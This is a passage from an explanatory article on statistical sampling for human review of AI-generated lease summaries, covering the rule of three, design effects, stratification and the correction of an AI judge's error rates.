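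The size of the population makes little difference to how many outputs need review, unless the population is small. GAO calculates that 225 records are enough for a population of 500 with an error rate of 1%, because the sample covers nearly half the population.

GAO also states, incorrectly, that finding one error in such a sample shows that the error rate is at least 1%. According to the manual's table, even if only one of the 500 records contained an error, a rate of 0.2%, a sample of 225 would have a 45% chance of including it.

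*Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling*, a report from an American national laboratory, describes clients who balk at samples of 300. It proposes smaller samples for auditors who already know something about the items, such as that they usually comply. With AI outputs, this knowledge may become outdated when the developer changes the model.

### When a sample contains no faults

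If reviewers find no faults, they can use the same equation to calculate how high the fault rate could plausibly be. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the 95% upper bound is roughly

p = 3/n

This is the rule of three. If a reviewer who catches every fault finds none in 300 independent outputs, the bound is 1%.

Medical researchers use the rule of three to estimate how common a side effect could be when no patient in a trial had it. If there were n patients, the 95% upper bound on the side effect's rate is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. Reviewers of AI outputs can also miss faults, so the formula becomes 3/(hn), where h is the share of faulty outputs the reviewer catches and n is the number reviewed.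 If a reviewer who catches 60% of faulty outputs finds none in 300, the upper bound on the fault rate is about 1.7%.

The result is an upper bound on the fault rate, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, warns that the rule can make unobserved side effects seem more common than they are. Finding no faults in 30 outputs gives an upper bound of 10%, but a nearly perfect system would usually produce no faults in 30 outputs either.

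### Ten summaries of one lease

These formulas assume that faults occur independently, but a confusing lease can cause the same mistake in every summary of it. Statisticians use the design effect to measure how much information a sample loses when it contains groups of similar items. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives the formula, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish devised. For batches of m outputs, it is

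design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between faults in the same batch. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent outputs that would carry about as much information on the fault rate.

With thirty batches of ten and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, so the 300 outputs are equivalent to about 55 independent ones. If the reviewer finds no faults, the approximate upper bound on the fault rate is 3/55, or 5.5%, instead of 1%.

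| Outputs per batch | Number of batches | Design effect (ρ = 0.5) | Effective sample size | Approximate upper bound, no faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1 | 300 | 1% |
| 2 | 150 | 1.5 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 60 | 3 | 100 | 3% |
| 10 | 30 | 5.5 | 55 | 5.5% |

The bounds for batches are rough, because the chance of finding no faults also depends on how the faults are spread. For the thirty batches of ten, the exact bound is about 5% if all the faults are in a few batches where about half the outputs are faulty. If instead each batch has an even chance of being all-or-nothing (every output is faulty or none is), and faults in the other batches are independent, ρ is still 0.5 but the bound is only 1.9%. The simple formula errs on the side of caution in both cases. The CDC, the American public health agency, uses effective sample sizes in its margins of error for survey percentages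 and describes its approach as generally conservative.

A sample without faults gives no information about ρ, the correlation between faults in the same batch, so reviewers have to estimate it from earlier batches or assume the worst case, in which the outputs in each batch always succeed or fail together. In that case, 30 batches count as only 30 observations, and the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is 9.5%.

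Evaluations of AI models often understate this kind of uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that standard errors can more than triple when the analysis allows for repeated answers to the same question, which corresponds to a design effect of more than nine. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

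The usual corrections for clustering also need enough batches, and *GYROval* gives the standard minimum as about 50. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the standard methods on test sets with fewer than a few hundred items.

Showing outputs together doesn't by itself cause this loss of information. If the company draws 300 summaries at random from the whole population and shows them in mixed batches of ten, the faults are no more clustered than if reviewers saw the summaries one at a time. The verdicts may still affect one another, as they did with the AI judges that Xie and Alanwar tested.

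Small matched batches can be worthwhile if they save enough time. Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to read a lease and two minutes to check each summary of it. In 60 hours, the reviewer could check 300 summaries of different leases, 514 summaries in pairs or 1,200 in batches of ten. With a ρ of 0.5, these give as much information as 300, 343 and 218 independent summaries. Pairs give the best estimate of the fault rate in this example, and batches of ten give the worst.

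### Estimating a rate and making comparisons

The correlation within matched batches makes them less useful for estimating a fault rate but more useful for comparing systems. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* explains why testing two models on the same questions is more powerful than comparing their averages. When the same questions are hard for both models, the difficulty cancels out of the difference between their scores.

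Suppose two models each get 10% of lease summaries wrong, reviewers have time to check 300 summaries, and faults in summaries of the same lease have a correlation of 0.5. The table gives the standard errors in percentage points.

| Sample | Overall fault rate | Difference between the models |
|---|---|---|
| 300 leases, half summarised by each model | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 150 leases, each summarised by both models | 2.1 | 2.4 |

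Using the same leases for both models makes the estimate of the overall fault rate about a fifth less precise, but reduces the error in the comparison by nearly a third.

The conflict is worse if reviewers choose batches because the outputs disagree. Suppose a company has 1,000 pairs of summaries with the same 10% fault rate and correlation, and that two wrong summaries of the same lease always match. Then 90 pairs have one wrong summary and 55 have two. Reviewers who check only the pairs that disagree will find 90 faults in 180 summaries, a rate of 50%. Dividing the 90 faults by all 2,000 summaries gives 4.5%, which is also wrong because it leaves out the 110 faults in pairs that agree.

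A random sample avoids this bias but usually produces mixed batches, which are poorly suited to comparison. The company could create matched batches by asking its AI system for more summaries of each lease, but those extra summaries don't belong in an estimate of how many customers received a wrong one, because no customer received them.

According to GAO's manual, a good audit sample should represent the population, find as many errors as possible so that people can correct them, cover the most valuable items, and be impossible for managers to predict. GAO acknowledges that no single sample can be the best in all four respects. For example, if 5% of records contain errors, a random sample of 100 will include only about five with errors, and auditors who can guess where errors are likely will find more by looking there.

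### Giving risky outputs more attention

Stratified sampling is a compromise between these aims. The auditor divides the population into groups, or strata, takes a random sample from each, and weights the results by group size.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 summaries describe complicated commercial leases and 9,000 describe standard residential ones. Reviewers check 150 of each and find 15 faults in the commercial summaries (10%) and three in the residential ones (2%). The fault rate in the sample is 18/300, or 6%, but this gives far too much weight to the commercial leases. The estimate for the population is

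0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%

Reviewers would have found only about eight faults in a simple random sample of 300. The estimate of the overall rate would have been slightly more precise, with a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points instead of 1.06. Stratification can make an estimate more precise, but here it made the estimate less precise because the reviewers spent half their time on a tenth of the population.

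Some outputs may be too important to review only by sampling. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify accepting sampling risk, and to sample from the rest. The auditors then add the errors found in the fully checked group to the errors projected for the rest.

A company could apply this to outputs flagged by an AI judge. Suppose the judge flags 400 of 10,000 summaries, and reviewers check all 400 and find 120 faults. They also check a random 300 of the 9,600 summaries that the judge passed, and find six faults. At that 2% rate, the passed summaries would contain 192 faults, making 312 in total. Because the sample contained only six faults, the true total could plausibly be from about 190 to 530. Even so, the judge probably missed more faults than it caught, which reviewers could not have learned from the flagged summaries alone.

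Lawyers also use random samples when they have too many documents to read before a court case. EDRM (2015), a guide to sampling for people who handle electronic evidence, covers how to estimate the share of documents relevant to a request.

If the AI judge replaces the people who check the random sample, its own errors affect the estimate. With a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F, the judge flags a share pH + (1 − p)F of outputs, so the true fault rate is

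p = (share flagged − F) / (H − F)

Suppose a judge with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% flags 12% of summaries. The formula gives a fault rate of 2.9%, so most of the flags are false alarms. A small error in either of the judge's rates can change this estimate a lot. If the false-alarm rate were really 8%, the fault rate would be 5.6%, and if it were 12%, the fault rate would be zero. People therefore have to measure both rates carefully on outputs with known answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Feng and colleagues (2026), who showed how to allow for an AI judge's mistakes when certifying that failures are rarer than a chosen limit.

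### A random sample first, then matched batches

An organisation can use one sample to estimate the fault rate and then use matched batches to find out why the faults occur.

In the first stage, reviewers take a random sample of 300 summaries and judge each one alone against its lease. Suppose they find nine faults, a rate of 3%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4% to 5.6%.

In the second stage, the AI system writes nine more summaries of each of the nine leases, and reviewers look at all ten summaries of a lease side by side. If the other nine are correct, the fault was probably an occasional slip, which comparing two summaries would usually reveal. If all ten contain the same fault, the cause is more likely to be the lease, the prompt or the model, and comparing summaries would not reveal it. The 81 extra summaries don't count towards the 3%.

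Reviewers can also look for a feature that the nine leases share. IAASA suggests that auditors who notice a common feature, such as a location or time period, may decide to check every item in the population that has it. If seven of the nine leases contain two notice clauses, the company could search for all the other leases with two notice clauses and check their summaries too.

The second stage should include some summaries that passed, because comparison may reveal omissions that the reviewers missed. Suppose they choose 50 of the 291 passed summaries at random, compare each with new summaries of the same lease, and confirm against the lease that one of the 50 was faulty. This suggests about six missed faults among the 291, which would raise the estimated fault rate from 3% to about 5%. An estimate based on one fault is very uncertain, so the company would need a larger second sample before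 relying on it.

The reviewers need to record their first verdict on each sampled summary before they see any other summaries of the same lease. They can then correct that verdict in the second stage and still know which problems they found by reading the summary alone and which they found only by comparing it with others.
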